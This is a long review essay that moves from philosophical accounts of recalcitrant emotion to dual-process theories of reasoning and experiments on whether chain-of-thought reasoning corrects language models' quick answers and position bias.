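Weakness of will may also begin only after the feeling. *Preparing for the worst* (Armitage 2025) reports Sabine Döring's view that a recalcitrant emotion makes a person irrational only if she acts on it or reasons in light of it. Döring gives the example of someone who believes she ought to go hiking in the Alps but whose fear of heights stops her from forming the intention. She would be irrational if she stayed at home, or if she spent the evening planning what to do when she froze on a ridge. If she went up trembling and thought no more about it, she would have nothing to correct. This answer is simple, but it rejects the judgement that the other accounts are meant to explain, which is that the fear itself is somehow irrational.

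### Attention and the inclination to believe

Brady thinks that an emotion inclines a person to accept a "construal", a way of seeing a situation as dangerous, shameful and so on. A man who hears a noise at night and fears a burglar listens for another noise, and if he hears it, he is ready to believe there is a burglar. When fear is recalcitrant, the person has already concluded that there is no danger. Brady thinks the fear is irrational because it still inclines the person to accept a construal they have rejected.

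He adds that she is wasting effort, like someone "preparing for a race that she sees no need to run". Precautions against an unlikely event can be worthwhile, as when a homeowner who doesn't expect a fire buys insurance for financial security. But someone who has satisfied herself that a dog is safe gains nothing by continuing to watch it. Brady thinks illusions are different because they don't capture attention in this way. A scientist who studies perception may stare at the Müller-Lyer lines for hours, but she can stop when she likes.

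Brady mainly aims to explain what is wrong with recalcitrant emotion, but his account also suggests how it might sustain itself. A person who can't stop checking a dog for signs of aggression will notice small twitches of its lip, and each one may renew the fear.

Tappolet rejects this proposal in *Emotion and Perception* because not every emotion holds attention on its object. Disgust often makes people look away, and boredom lets the mind drift. Yet a viewer can be bored by a film she judges to be fascinating. Her boredom conflicts with her judgement as much as a fear of dogs might, and she can't be wasting attention on the film if she is hardly watching it. Tappolet also thinks that illusions do incline people to believe them, since someone who sees a straight stick in water is tempted to think it is bent. These objections leave Brady with a plausible account of fear and shame, but not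 of recalcitrant emotion in general. Even for fear, it would be evidence against his account if distracting frightened people didn't make them less inclined to believe in the danger.

### Fears that a person could unlearn

Tappolet defends the comparison with perception. On her theory, fear is a perception of something as fearsome, and a recalcitrant fear is a kind of illusion. She keeps encapsulation, which she lists among the features that emotions share with sensory experience. Her explanation of why a fear persists is therefore close to Griffiths's, but she adds an explanation of why people criticise the fear.

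Tappolet points out that emotional dispositions are plastic. They depend on culture and upbringing and can change a good deal over a lifetime. Even the rhesus monkey's fear of snakes, which researchers generally consider innate, appears only after a young monkey has seen other monkeys react to snakes with fear. A person can hope to lose her fear of dogs, whereas nobody can learn to see the Müller-Lyer lines as equal. Majeed, in *The “Puzzle” of Emotional Plasticity*, describes Tappolet as relying on the principle that "ought implies can". Because a person can do something about her fear, it makes sense to demand that she change it, though perhaps not immediately.

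This account has the advantage of covering boredom and disgust as well as fear. But a response doesn't seem to be irrational just because it can be changed. If six weeks of exercises could make the Müller-Lyer lines look equal, a viewer who hadn't done them would not be irrational for seeing the lines as unequal. Grzankowski's snake example is also a problem for Tappolet, because a disposition to jump back from brightly coloured snakes is worth keeping. The person in his example has no bad disposition to unlearn, but her fear still conflicts with her judgement while both last.

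Tappolet's account would also fail if people still considered a fear irrational after learning that no treatment or experience could change it. Majeed thinks philosophers still need to explain how a system that is unaffected by a person's judgement today can come to reflect it in a year. He suggests, following the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, that any modules the mind has are products of development and not fixed from birth.

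### Alief

After a glass walkway opened 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon in March 2007, a reporter saw one visitor clutching the side and a security guard, afraid to move towards the transparent middle. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, observes that people who step onto the walkway must believe that it will hold. She calls the state that frightens them anyway an "alief". In this alief, the appearance of a cliff edge automatically triggers, by association, a feeling of fear and the first movements of a retreat.

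Gendler also discusses experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. In one, participants ate a piece of high-quality chocolate fudge. The experimenters then offered them two more pieces, one shaped like a muffin and the other like dog faeces. They knew the ingredients were identical but were strikingly reluctant to eat the one shaped like faeces.

Gendler rules out several more familiar explanations of such behaviour. The participants are not trying to fool anyone, and they are not deceiving themselves, since they readily agree that the fudge is only fudge. Hedging against a small risk doesn't explain the behaviour either, because a man who shrieks at a green slime in a horror film doesn't leave the cinema relieved that it stayed on the screen. Nor does forgetting explain every case. Gendler once borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home, and while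 explaining this she began searching her bag for the wallet to put the money in.

On this account, a fear lasts because its trigger lasts: the glass still looks like empty air however much the visitor learns about the steel supporting it. Gendler's companion paper, *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (2008), describes an alief as an innate or habitual propensity to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way. An alief therefore doesn't require a module, since it can be a habit like reaching for a wallet when handed money, and nobody would expect that habit to have a specialised system with its own circuits.

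Gendler calls aliefs "arational", so on her view the fear on the walkway is no more open to rational criticism than an illusion is. To explain why people still criticise such fears, she would need to find the fault elsewhere, perhaps in a person's failure to retrain a bad habit.

Other philosophers doubt that the new category is necessary. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. A participant might refuse the fudge, for instance, because she doesn't want something that looks like faeces in her mouth. Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, relates the dispute to a disagreement about whether people believe what they sincerely endorse or what their actions and feelings suggest. If actions and feelings count, it is less obvious that the woman clutching the guard believed the glass was safe.

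Gendler's account can be tested on the walkway. If a visitor's fear depends on how things look, covering the glass with an opaque mat should calm her more than a lecture on engineering. If the lecture calmed her at once while the view stayed the same, that would count against Gendler. Jealousy and guilt are harder to test, because there is often no particular appearance for an experimenter to alter. Gendler's 2007 draft of the paper also allows features of a person's internal environment, presumably including her thoughts, to activate an alief. A defender could then attribute almost any stubborn emotion to an alief, unless she had to specify the association before seeing the emotion persist.

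### What the charge of irrationality can settle

Benbaji, Brady and Tappolet all try to account for the intuition that recalcitrant emotions are irrational, and critics reject theories that make them too irrational or not irrational enough. Majeed warns that the intuition is too coarse for this purpose, partly because philosophers use "recalcitrant emotion" for different things. One person's fear of a dog may rest on no judgement at all, while another's may rest on an unconscious judgement that the dog is dangerous. Both fears can conflict with a considered judgement that the dog is harmless, but only the second person is contradicting herself. In Greenspan's original example, a rabid dog had bitten the frightened woman, which Majeed thinks makes her fear far more reasonable than that of someone with no such history.

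Standards of rationality also conflict. Majeed imagines a man on safari who sees a lion, wrongly judges that it is tame, and feels afraid. His fear serves its purpose by drawing his attention to a real danger. From his own point of view, however, he is irrational, because he fears an animal he believes is harmless. Majeed counts at least ten ways in which a recalcitrant emotion might be irrational, depending on which principle it violates and whether it does so in fact or only in the person's own eyes. Until philosophers agree on which of these matter, he considers it "ill-advised" to use the intuition that recalcitrant emotions are irrational to inform a theory of emotion.

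He makes an exception for the argument against judgementalism, because contradictory judgements violate perhaps the most central principle of rationality. For other theories, he considers a principle that requires people to revise either the emotion or the judgement when the two conflict. This principle could apply to emotions and not to illusions because emotions push people to act against their own goals, and some emotions are painful. But it also depends on Tappolet's claim that emotions can change. If they couldn't, the principle would always require people to revise the judgement, and a jealous woman who had every reason to trust her partner would have to stop trusting him to match her jealousy.

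Majeed leaves open whether philosophers will find a principle they can agree on. If they don't, he suggests that they could stop requiring a theory of emotion to explain the irrationality. The theories that Brady rejected for attributing too little irrationality would then be candidates again, though they would still need to explain why the woman's jealousy continues.

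## Dual-process theories and the human experiments behind them

A recalcitrant fear and the judgement it conflicts with are different kinds of mental state. Psychologists of reasoning study conflicts between two answers to the same question, which are closer to a language model guessing "2" and then reasoning its way to "3". Their best-known example comes from a short test that Shane Frederick published in 2005. Someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball. The bat is $1 dearer than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs.

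Most people answer 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. If x is the price of the ball in dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so

x + (x + 1) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. People who say 10 cents seem to have solved x + 1 = 1.10 instead, as if the bat cost $1 rather than $1 more than the ball.

In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) gave the bat-and-ball problem to 104 people online with no time limit, after excluding 19 others who had seen it before and got it right. Only 21.2% solved it, although anyone who went to secondary school has met equations of this kind. Frederick thought the arithmetic so easy that "catching [the] error is tantamount to solving the problem". *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* treats this as an open question,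 because the ability to check an answer may be separate from the ability to calculate a better one. Someone could suspect that 10 cents is wrong and still not find 5, partly because of trouble with the algebra.

### Three ways to combine fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theories attribute the two answers to two kinds of thinking. On the usual description, Type 1 processes are fast, autonomous and unconscious, and don't need working memory, which holds a small amount of information while a person uses it. Type 2 processes are slow, conscious and controlled, and depend heavily on working memory. The theories disagree about when each kind of process runs and which answers it can produce.

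Steven Sloman argued in 1996 that two systems of reasoning work on a problem at the same time. An associative system responds to similarity and to what usually goes together, while a rule-based system applies rules such as those of arithmetic. Because they run in parallel, they can produce contradictory answers, and a person can still find one answer compelling after accepting the other. Sloman took such cases as evidence for two systems and compared them to the Müller-Lyer illusion. The blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* describes a similar experience, in which the wrong answer still comes to mind insistently enough to distract someone who has thought about the problem at length.

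It is less clear that such a person *believes* the ball costs 10 cents. An answer can keep coming to mind without the person accepting it. A single system could also produce the recurring answer by returning to the same thought.

Jonathan Evans, Keith Stanovich and Daniel Kahneman put the two kinds of thinking in sequence. In this "default-interventionist" account, Type 1 thinking first produces an intuitive answer, such as 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem. Type 2 thinking may then check and replace it, but people avoid mental effort, so they often accept the default. According to the account, people who get the problem right have usually started with 10 cents and corrected it. The account is about problems in which a tempting intuitive answer conflicts with logic, mathematics or probability. It doesn't imply that intuition is always wrong or deliberation always right. Educated adults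 know that 2 + 2 is 4 without working it out, and people sometimes reason their way into a mistake.

Wim De Neys (2023) rejects part of this sequence. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, he argues that many dual-process theories assume "exclusivity", the idea that deliberation can produce an answer that intuition can't. He thinks fast thinking can produce several competing intuitions, including the logically correct one, and that the strongest usually becomes the person's first answer. If two intuitions are about equally strong, the person feels uncertain and starts to deliberate.

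De Neys uses a game with two trays of marbles to explain exclusivity. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. A player who wants a red marble should draw from the small tray, which gives her a 10% chance rather than 9%, but people are often tempted by the large one because it has more red marbles. Under a theory that assumes exclusivity, a player has to deliberate to take the ratio into account. De Neys says that some players may sense at once that the ratio matters, even if the nine red marbles influence them more.

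His account also explains what makes people start deliberating, which both of the others have trouble explaining. If slow thinking runs alongside fast thinking on every problem, as in Sloman's account, people deliberate even on questions as easy as half of $100. If it starts only when needed, something has to detect the need. A person whose fast thinking has produced only "10 cents" has no reason to doubt the answer, and slow thinking can't help her spot the mistake before it has started. A second intuition, even a weak one, would give her a reason to hesitate.

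### Answering the same problem twice

For a long time the main evidence for the corrective sequence was that people who answered such problems correctly took longer than people who gave the intuitive answer. But people who answered slowly and correctly may have deliberated from the start, without ever considering the intuitive answer. Bago and De Neys (*Fast logic?*, 2017) therefore asked people for two answers to each problem, one immediately and one after as much thought as they liked. Valerie Thompson and her colleagues had introduced this two-response design, but their participants might have deliberated before giving the first answer, so Bago and De Neys tried to prevent that.

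Bago and De Neys used two kinds of problem. In one, participants read, for example, that a study included 995 engineers and 5 boxers and that one person in it was strong. They chose which group the person probably belonged to. The stereotype fits a boxer, but engineers far outnumber boxers, and Bago and De Neys counted "engineer" as correct. The other problems were syllogisms, in which participants judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. Some conclusions were believable but invalid. For instance, "roses are flowers" doesn't follow from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water." Each participant saw eight problems of each kind. The intuitive and logical answers conflicted in half of them and agreed in the other half.

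To set a time limit, Bago and De Neys asked 52 other people to just read the problems and click on an answer at random. This took 2.92 seconds on average for the group problems and 2.62 seconds for the syllogisms, so they allowed 3 seconds. They reasoned that someone with only enough time to read a problem would have little left for deliberation.

In one of four experiments, 101 participants had no time limit but were told to give the first answer that came to mind. In another, 104 participants had to answer within the 3-second limit. The other two burdened participants' working memory while they gave their initial answer, one without the time limit and one with it. *Adieu Bias*, which also uses the two-response design, describes a typical memory task. Participants see four dots in a three-by-three grid, answer the problem, and then pick the pattern they saw from four options.

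Each pair of answers can follow one of four patterns: wrong both times, wrong then right, right both times, or right then wrong. The default-interventionist account predicts almost only "wrong both times" and "wrong then right" on conflict problems. Bago and De Neys found that people were also frequently right both times. Participants gave these correct initial answers quickly and with high confidence, and the results hardly differed between the four experiments.

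Each problem offered only two options, so a random guess would be right half the time. Guessing probably produced some of the correct initial answers, but people who are guessing should not be highly confident. Correct answers did not become much rarer when participants had to meet a deadline and remember a pattern, as they should have if they had come from hidden deliberation.

In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) then applied the design to the bat-and-ball problem itself, in seven studies that combined time pressure with a memory task. According to Boissin and colleagues' summary of this and similar work, more of the people who finally answered correctly had been right from the start than had corrected a wrong initial answer. Correct initial answers were still rare overall, because most people got these problems wrong both times. If 20 out of 100 people end up with the correct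 answer of 5 cents, the corrective account implies that nearly all 20 first thought of 10 cents, whereas these studies suggest that more than 10 gave the correct answer immediately.

### Learning a better intuition

Correct intuitions can come from practice. The blogger who still feels the pull of 10 cents finds another of Frederick's problems easy. In it, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. The question is how long the patch takes to cover half the lake. Many people say 24 days, but to someone used to exponential growth, that feels wrong and 47 comes to mind at once.

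In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave people 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem, some with a conflict and some without, to see whether repetition would help. A few participants worked out the solution without having it explained to them, and after that their quick answers were usually correct as well.

Boissin and colleagues explained the bat-and-ball problem to people instead. They pointed out that a 10-cent ball would make the total $1.20 and that a 5-cent ball gives the right total. In their preliminary test, the share of correct answers rose from 21.2% on the original problem to 68.3% on a similar one about a banana and an apple. After another explanation, participants had 6.5 seconds in all for a problem about pens and pencils. Of the 89 who answered in time, 53.9% were right, compared with 24.7% of the same people on the original problem. This comparison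 overstates the gain, because the quick problem offered four options and the original had none, so guessing on the quick problem would be right a quarter of the time.

The main studies were a better test because they compared people who had received an explanation with a control group and asked everyone for two answers. After the explanation, most people gave the right answer even under time pressure and a memory load, and the effect lasted at least two months. They may have learned a shortcut, such as halving what is left after subtraction, rather than come to understand the algebra intuitively. Either way, they could now reach an answer without the deliberation it had once required, which is hard to reconcile with exclusivity.

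### How much trouble this makes for the corrective account

The default-interventionist account allows that intuition sometimes gets such problems right, but the findings challenge its explanation of why people succeed or fail. On this account, people who answer correctly usually do so by correcting themselves, which implies that people who answer wrongly need to reflect more and that intuition is something to overcome. But if many of the people who answer correctly were right from the start, they differ from everyone else at least partly in their intuitions.

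Studies using other methods support De Neys. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that time pressure and memory load reduce analytical answers only slightly. Dual-process theories of cooperation similarly predict that limiting deliberation will change how generous people are, because they attribute either selfish or generous choices to intuition. A 2019 meta-analysis by David Rand found that experiments which limited deliberation or favoured intuition raised generous choices by just 3.1% on average.

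People who answer wrongly also seem to notice that something is wrong. They take longer and feel less confident when a problem contains a conflict than when it doesn't. In *Fast and slow thinking* (Bago, Frey and colleagues), electrical recordings from the scalp showed that the brain responds to such conflicts early. Simon Handley and his colleagues found that logic can also interfere with judgments of believability. When people were asked only whether a conclusion was believable, they were slower and made more mistakes if its believability conflicted with its logical validity.

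Defenders of the corrective account can question whether the initial answers were free of deliberation. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* acknowledges that there is no established time limit or memory load beyond which deliberation is impossible. It therefore shortened its time limit from 6 seconds to 5.5 and enlarged the pattern that people had to remember. Defenders could still ask for a shorter limit, though at some point people wouldn't have time to read the question. Others say the experiments challenge a view that dual-process theorists no longer hold. Thompson and Ian Newman wrote in 2020 that these theorists had abandoned exclusivity long before.

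Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, agrees with De Neys about exclusivity but thinks both sides rely too much on tasks in which one process interferes with another. Such tasks show little about how the disrupted process would work on its own. Someone who says "10 cents" under pressure may have no logical intuition, or may have one that a stronger intuition overrides.

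In *The formation and revision of intuitions*, Meyer and Frederick (2023) report a different problem for the corrective account. They ran 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly on the bat-and-ball problem, and tried various ways of getting people to reflect. People often kept the wrong answer, many of them even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Meyer and Frederick conclude that fast processes often override or corrupt slow ones.

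Meyer and Frederick's result is a closer human counterpart to persistence in a language model than fear of a harmless dog is, because the person still answers 10 cents after she has had the means to correct it. More time to think therefore wouldn't be enough to remove the error. But the result can be explained without a sealed module, since someone can see the arithmetic and misread it, or trust her own answer more. Explanations like the one Boissin and colleagues gave also change many people's answers within minutes.

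### Whether there are two types of thinking

Participants in these disputes assume that thinking comes in two types. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul questioned the evidence for this in 2009, as did David Melnikoff and John Bargh in *The Mythical Number Two* in 2018. They doubt that the features assigned to each type reliably occur together. If a process can be fast or slow, conscious or unconscious, intended or unintended, and easy or demanding, there are sixteen possible combinations, and a theory of two types is right only if most thinking falls into two of them. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that researchers have hardly tested whether the features go together, and that in many cases they don't. A skilled typist, for example, intends to write each word and can stop when she likes, but she finds the keys quickly and with little attention.

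The bat-and-ball problem may be another awkward case. The answer "10 cents" comes quickly, yet people can often say that they got it by taking $1 from $1.10. *Tell Us What You Really Think*, which studied what people say aloud as they solve such problems, separates whether a person accepts her initial impulse automatically from whether she is conscious of her reasoning, since an answer can be both automatic and conscious.

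*Precise/not precise (PNP)* goes further and questions whether 10 cents is an intuition at all. It follows the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who distinguished intuitive from analytic thinking by the errors each produces. Intuitive estimates tend to scatter around the right value, as guesses about a person's weight do. Analytic thinking is usually exact, but someone who follows the wrong procedure can reach a precise wrong answer. Most people who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong answer exactly 10 cents, which looks more like the result of doing the wrong sum correctly than a rough impression. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* (2025) takes the same view and calls the dual-process explanation an oversimplification. The argument is persuasive about how people arrive at 10 cents, but it doesn't show that they deliberated, since a well-practised subtraction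 can be both exact and automatic.

Evans and Stanovich had responded to Keren and Schul and other critics in 2013, five years before Melnikoff and Bargh's paper. They distinguished the features that define each type of process from those that tend to accompany it. Type 1 processes don't require working memory and are autonomous, meaning they run without controlled attention once triggered. Type 2 processes require working memory and let people reason about hypothetical situations without confusing those situations with their beliefs about the real world. The two types also typically differ in speed, consciousness and correctness, but these differences don't define them, so a fast Type 2 process or a conscious Type 1 process is not a counterexample.

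Separating defining features from typical ones answers the objection that the listed features don't always occur together, but it makes the theory harder to test. If speed is only a typical feature, a 3-second deadline can't establish that an answer came from a Type 1 process. Memory load is a better test because it targets a defining feature, although even a heavy load may leave some working memory free. Evans and Stanovich would also need evidence that autonomy and independence from working memory go together, because otherwise Melnikoff and Bargh's objection would apply to the two remaining features.

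### What each account predicts for a language model

The labels "System 1" and "System 2" don't fit language models well. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), which tests models on variants of the bat-and-ball problem, calls them System 1 thinkers "on the surface" because each token comes from one automatic pass, but allows that a chain of thought can work like System 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) calls the same kind of model a "System 2 machine" because it produces text one token at a time and can reason at length. Each label fits part of what a model does, so it is more useful to ask what would happen in a model if a given account were true of it.

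Behaviour alone may not be enough to tell the accounts apart. If a model keeps answering "two legs" after it has reasoned and been told to ignore what is normal, some part of it may be unable to use that information, the reasoning may have failed to correct a default, or "two" may have been much stronger than a competing answer that was present all along. The accounts' predictions about the model's activations differ more clearly. If the model had parallel systems of the kind Sloman describes, the fast answer would stay active even after reasoning had reached a different one. Competing answers within one system could also stay active, so this finding would not show that a model contains two systems.

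| Account | What reasoning does to the answer | What an instruction does | What is found inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular impenetrability | Leaves the fast evaluation unchanged; the final answer changes only if another part of the model overrides it | Leaves the fast evaluation unchanged, however clear the wording | A component whose output stays the same when the instruction or the reasoning changes, although other parts of the model register the change |
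| A default that reasoning may correct | Sometimes replaces the habitual answer with a better one, and otherwise leaves it in place | Helps mainly by prompting more reasoning; does little when the model must answer directly | Only the habitual answer before the reasoning; the alternative appears as the model reasons |
| Competing answers within one system | Strengthens one of the answers already present, for better or worse | Shifts the balance by degrees, even in a direct answer | Signs of both answers before the reasoning, with their relative strength predicting which one wins |

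## The same question answered with and without reasoning

The accounts above differ on how reasoning affects a fast answer. A simple test is to ask a model the same question twice, once with a chain of thought and once without.

### Errors that appeared and then disappeared

Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 150 new problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, as the bat-and-ball problem does. They gave them to a series of OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, and gave a few to each of 455 people. In one, a version of the lily-pad problem, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The cave is half full after 59 days, but the tempting answer is 30.

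The smallest models mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting. GPT-1, for example, answered "a lot". Larger models began to give the tempting wrong answer, and the biggest GPT-3 models gave it to between 70% and 90% of the problems, compared with 55% for people. The later ChatGPT models made this error much less often. The GPT-3.5 version got 59% of the problems right and gave the tempting answer to 15%, while the GPT-4 version got 96% right and never gave the tempting answer. People got only 38% right. The tempting error was therefore a sign of progress at first, since a model has to follow a problem fairly well to make it.

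Most of ChatGPT's replies also included written working, whereas earlier models had answered in a phrase or a sentence. To test whether the working explained the improvement, Hagendorff and colleagues made an older model write out its working and stopped the newer ones from doing so. When they added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the prompt, GPT-3-davinci-003 always showed its working, which it had never done before. Its tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because other mistakes rose from 15% to 43%.

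Telling the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer, with no explanation, made much less difference. The GPT-3.5 version's score didn't change significantly. The GPT-4 version gave the tempting answer to 10% of the problems but still got 88% right. It could usually avoid the tempting answer without written reasoning, much as people in Boissin and colleagues' studies could answer quickly and correctly after a short explanation.

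These models may have been trained on such problems. The three original problems are well known, and their solutions were probably in the training data, so Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new ones. But the new problems have the same structure. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more than the camera, so the shortcut of subtracting $1 from the total and halving the result still gives the camera's price.

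In a further experiment, GPT-3-davinci-003 easily picked up this kind of shortcut from solved examples in its prompt. Its accuracy on problems like the one about the cave rose from 12% to 92% after seven examples, and on bat-and-ball problems it rose from 0% to about 78% after 30. ChatGPT's training data may well have included many more examples. If so, its good direct answers are evidence that training can replace one fast answer with a better one for a familiar type of problem, but weak evidence about how models handle tempting errors in general.

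### Wrong answers that return after reasoning

Overall percentages don't show what happened to each question. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) asked Qwen3-8B each question twice, first for a direct answer and then with a full chain of thought. They counted how often the model repeated a wrong direct answer after reasoning, and ran the same test on an 80-billion-parameter model from the same family.

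The questions came from three collections. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in 14 fields. In MuSR, the model reads a story and has to work out, for example, how best to divide jobs among a team. DetectBench contains puzzles whose clues are scattered through a text. The last column of this table is the product of the two before it.

| Model | Questions | Direct answer wrong | Share of those errors that reasoning repeated | Repeated errors as a share of all questions |
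|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 52.29% | 26.23% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | MuSR | 42.00% | 61.90% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | DetectBench | 43.53% | 35.54% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MMLU-Pro | 41.43% | 32.41% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MuSR | 37.50% | 58.67% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | DetectBench | 39.07% | 34.86% | 13.6% |

Qwen3-8B's direct answers were wrong on 183 of the 350 MMLU-Pro questions, and it repeated 48 of those errors after reasoning. On MuSR, its direct answers were wrong on 84 of the 200 questions, and it repeated 52 of those errors.

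Some of these repeats would happen by chance. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so a model that guessed blindly the second time would repeat about 10% of its errors, or 18. MuSR's questions about teams have three options and those about object locations have about four, so blind guessing would repeat roughly 29% of the errors, or about 25. Qwen3-8B repeated 48 errors on MMLU-Pro and 52 on MuSR, more than twice as many as chance would predict in each case.

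The rate is higher on MuSR partly because its questions have fewer options, but reasoning also helped less there. Qwen3-8B got 58% of the MuSR questions right when it answered directly and 60% after reasoning. On MMLU-Pro its accuracy rose from 48% to 71%.

Earlier work had also found that the value of deliberation depends on the task. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of two small models to prefer either intuitive or analytical answers. The analytical versions did better at arithmetic and at manipulating symbols, and the intuitive ones did better on common-sense questions. Both kinds of answer averaged a little over 80 tokens in the training examples, so the experiment compared two styles of answer, not answers with and without written reasoning.

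Another of Shen and Yao's experiments counts against a general tendency for models to stick to their first answer, which repeated errors might suggest. They took an answer from Qwen3-8B partway through its reasoning, when it was already confident. If its final answer was different, they showed the model both answers without saying which was which and asked it to choose. It chose the final answer in 95.1% of cases on MMLU-Pro and 97.7% on MuSR, even when that answer was wrong. The percentages imply that the model chose the earlier answer in none of the 18 MuSR cases where only that answer was right, and in one of the 15 such cases on MMLU-Pro.

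The earlier answer in this experiment came after some reasoning, unlike the direct answer in the first experiment. Still, a model that generally favored its earlier answers should have chosen it more often. Whatever makes a model return to a wrong direct answer seems to act while the model is solving the question, not when it compares two finished answers.

The preference for the final answer may partly reflect a preference for longer reasoning. When three other models compared the full reasoning behind both answers, they also chose the final answer more than 90% of the time. Shen and Yao then replaced the reasoning with summaries of similar length, and the figure fell to 69.8% on MuSR and 61.7% on MMLU-Pro.

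### Persistence or shared ignorance

The same error can appear in both answers without the first carrying over to the second, although Shen and Yao's term for the repeated errors, "initial-answer persistence", implies that it does. Suppose a chemistry question depends on a constant that the model learned wrongly in training. Answering directly, the model picks option C. With a chain of thought, it uses the right method but the wrong constant, and arrives at C again. Both answers result from the same mistake, and the model would have reached C by reasoning even if nobody had asked for a direct answer.

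Nor is this persistence, because the reasoning itself leads to C instead of opposing it.

Other results from the same paper make a shared source of error plausible. Shen and Yao had models answer each question 20 times and looked at the questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers clustered on one option more than an even spread would produce, and on many questions they were all the same. The attempts were separate, so none could have copied an earlier answer. The clustering was stronger in larger models and in models built for reasoning.

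They also looked at questions on which Qwen3-8B's mid-reasoning and final answers differed. Three other models answered these questions from scratch, and then three fresh runs of Qwen3-8B did the same. On 26 questions that required combining facts from several sources, the panel of other models answered 14 correctly and the panel of fresh runs only five. Many of the questions were therefore answerable, but Qwen3-8B kept missing them even in runs that couldn't see its earlier answers. At least one of the other models was far larger, so it may have known more.

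Some of the repeated errors may still be cases of persistence, where a fast evaluation steers the chain of thought towards the same wrong answer. Distinguishing these from cases where the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly either way requires evidence beyond the two answers, such as a correct answer to the same question in another form, or signs in the activations that the fast answer influenced the reasoned one.

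### Moving the correct answer

One way to ask a question in another form is to reorder its options. Models often favour an option because of its place in the list, whatever it contains. To measure this, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, took about 14,000 four-option questions from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. They put the correct answer at A in every question, then at B, C and D in turn. Their measure of bias is

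Δ = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

across the four positions. A model that scores 80% when the answer is always A and 72% when it is always D, with the other positions in between, has a Δ of 8 points. Ignorance alone can't produce a large gap, because the questions are the same each time. But a model that picks A whenever it doesn't know the answer will also have a gap, so Δ doesn't show that the habit overrode anything the model knew.

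Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in six of the eight models. It fell from 12.1 points to 2.7 in Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 in DeepSeek-V4. It stayed at 3.6 in GPT-5.2 and rose from 1.6 to 3.4 in DeepSeek-V3.2. When the prompt also contained five solved examples, GPT-5.2's gap was 8.1 points with reasoning and 2.2 without it.

Li and colleagues conclude that models which reason at length before answering are "nearly immune" to position bias. On multiple-choice questions, their evidence comes from two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and the second had little bias to remove. Shorter step-by-step reasoning was less reliable outside English. With it, GPT-5.2 still showed a position-bias gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B showed a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic.

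Reasoning also helps only a little when a model writes the questions itself. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that reasoning versions of models spread the correct answers slightly more evenly over the options but still showed substantial bias.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tried to create a position bias by planting a cue that favoured option B in medical questions. GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no net shift towards B. Gemini's accuracy was 97% when the cue favoured a wrong answer and 80% when it favoured the right one, the reverse of what such a bias would produce. We can't tell from these results whether reasoning is why the cue failed.

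In four small models, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that reasoning could make position bias worse. They asked each model to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, and also presented every pair in the opposite order. They described the model's preference for A, measured in log-odds, as

Δu = α + θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR

where Δμ is the difference in expected return and ΔR is the difference in a quantity that rises with risk. The constant α is the advantage A keeps when the two portfolios are identical, so it measures position bias.

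When Llama-3.1-8B answered directly, α was 0.172, which means odds of about 1.2 to 1 in favour of A when the portfolios were otherwise equal. When it explained its reasoning first, α rose to 2.628, or odds of about 14 to 1. The bias also grew in Ministral-3-8B, from 0.384 to 1.520, and in Gemma-2-9B, from 0.717 to 2.134. In Qwen3-8B, α fell from 0.305 to −1.141, so the bias reversed to favour the second option.

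Some of the increase may reflect greater decisiveness in general, since reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to expected return. But in Llama that response grew less than fivefold while α grew about fifteenfold, and α also grew proportionally more in Ministral and Gemma. The reversal in Qwen3-8B is harder to interpret because, with random selections of portfolio pairs, its α was already close to −1 without reasoning.

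These results contradict Li and colleagues' less directly than they seem to. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, and its gap on MMLU narrowed slightly with reasoning, from 6.6 points to 5.0, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference in results. The task may matter more, because an MMLU question has a correct answer that reasoning can find, whereas a choice between a safer portfolio and a more profitable one may not.

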